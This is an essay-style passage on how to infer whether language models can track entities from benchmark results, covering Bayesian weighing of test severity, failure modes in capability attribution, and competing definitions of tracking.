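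What Rushing recommends instead is to ask how likely the behaviour would be under each explanation of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that we start with a probability of 0.5 that a model tracks entities. If it does, it has a 0.9 chance of passing the basic boxes test. If it doesn't, it still has a 0.6 chance, because many such models use the last-mention rule. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives

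(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

On a stricter test that only 0.1 of the models without the ability would pass, the same calculation gives 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

| Test | Chance of passing with the ability | Chance of passing without it | Probability of the ability after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Stricter | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
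| Stricter, in an awkward format | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.36 |

More basic items would hardly help. A model that uses the last-mention rule will get a thousand right as easily as ten, so the chance of passing without the ability stays near 0.6.

The last row shows why a severe test can still be a poor guide to what a model lacks. The test is severe by Friedman and Duede's definition because few models without the ability would pass it. But when they apply the idea, they also want a failure to make it almost certain that the ability is absent. That requires nearly every model with the ability to pass, and an awkward format can make too many of them fail.

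Konigsberg could reply that nobody knows these likelihoods, because nobody can list all the mechanisms in M(o). This is the best objection to the Bayesian approach. Li and colleagues' beaker results, for example, looked stronger than they were because their baseline left out one of the shortcuts. A figure of 0.1 is only as reliable as our knowledge of the shortcuts. Studying a model's internals can help by revealing shortcuts nobody had thought of.

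### Two opposite mistakes

Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways of underrating language models. One, auxiliary oversight, is to assume that failure always means the ability is missing. A model that has the ability may fail because of format effects, or because it did not do enough processing before it had to answer. One experimental model, which can repeat its internal processing, got a question wrong after a few repetitions and right after more. Another process may also interfere with the ability. Small networks trained on a form of addition had already learned a general method, but memorised answers interfered with it on new sums until further training removed them.

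The other mistake, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a successful strategy because people don't use it. Millière and Rathkopf's example is also addition. A system that adds by a general method is competent even if the method looks nothing like ours, unlike a system with a huge table of memorised sums, which can't deal with new ones.

Someone might use these two principles together to excuse anything, by putting every failure down to interference and accepting every odd strategy as an alternative. Millière and Rathkopf partly guard against this by attributing a failure to an outside factor only if its cause lies in parts of the system that don't help to explain its successes.

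The boxes task offers examples of both kinds of failure. If the prompt's wording stops a model from saying that a box is empty, the cause lies outside the ability. But when CodeLlama-13B leaves out the second pill, it does so because of the same mark that helps it leave out objects correctly on ordinary items. That failure counts against the model's strategy, whether or not people use the same one.

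### Does gathering the facts when asked count as tracking?

The study of the boxes task found signs that models gather the relevant facts once they reach the question, rather than keeping a running record. Whether this is entity tracking depends on the definition.

- **By answers.** A system tracks entities if it gives the right state after any sequence of changes, within a stated range of lengths and wordings.
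- **By updating.** A system tracks entities if it represents the state of things and revises that representation as changes occur.

Suppose one shop keeps a running count of its stock, while another keeps every receipt and works out the stock when someone asks. If their sums are right, both shops track their stock by the first definition, but only the one with the running count does by the second. A nomological network defines a capacity by its expected links to other capacities and tests, so it could include either version.

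The definitions agree about some new tests and differ about others. The table shows what each predicts for a model that tracks entities.

| New test | Defined by answers | Defined by updating |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one of two pills and ask about the other | Right answer | Right answer |
| Move the unnamed contents of a box | Right answer | Right answer, and the model represents what the box held before the move |
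| Look inside the model for a box's contents before the question | No prediction | The contents are there |
| Alter the contents that the model has stored, halfway through the text | No prediction | Later answers change to match |

CodeLlama-13B falls short on both definitions, since it often loses track of the second pill and there is no good evidence that it keeps a running record. Llama-3.1-70B comes closer to meeting the definition based on answers, but it also loses track of the pill on some items. A model that gathered the facts only at the end and got every item right would meet that definition but not the one that requires a running record.

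Judged by its answers alone, Block's machine would count as tracking entities, because its table has an entry for every text. Millière and Rathkopf reject lookup tables because they fail on new cases, but this table already covers every case. To exclude the machine, a definition of entity tracking has to refer to how the answers are produced. This hardly matters for systems that could exist, since a wide enough range of test items already rules out lookup tables.

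Internal evidence is also relevant even if tracking is defined by a model's answers. That definition covers every item in the stated range, but researchers can test only some of them. Knowing how a model gets its answers helps them judge whether it will get the untested items right, even though the process isn't part of the definition.

Defining tracking as updating also requires defining an update. Test items that move contents without naming them require a model to combine changes in the right order, and it seems to matter little whether the model does this while reading the text or after the question. But a model could combine neighbouring changes in pairs, as with the card swaps described earlier, and so work out where the ball is after four swaps in a shell game without representing where it was after the third. This model would not be tracking the ball under a strict definition, but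 it would be under a looser one that includes any method of combining the changes in order.
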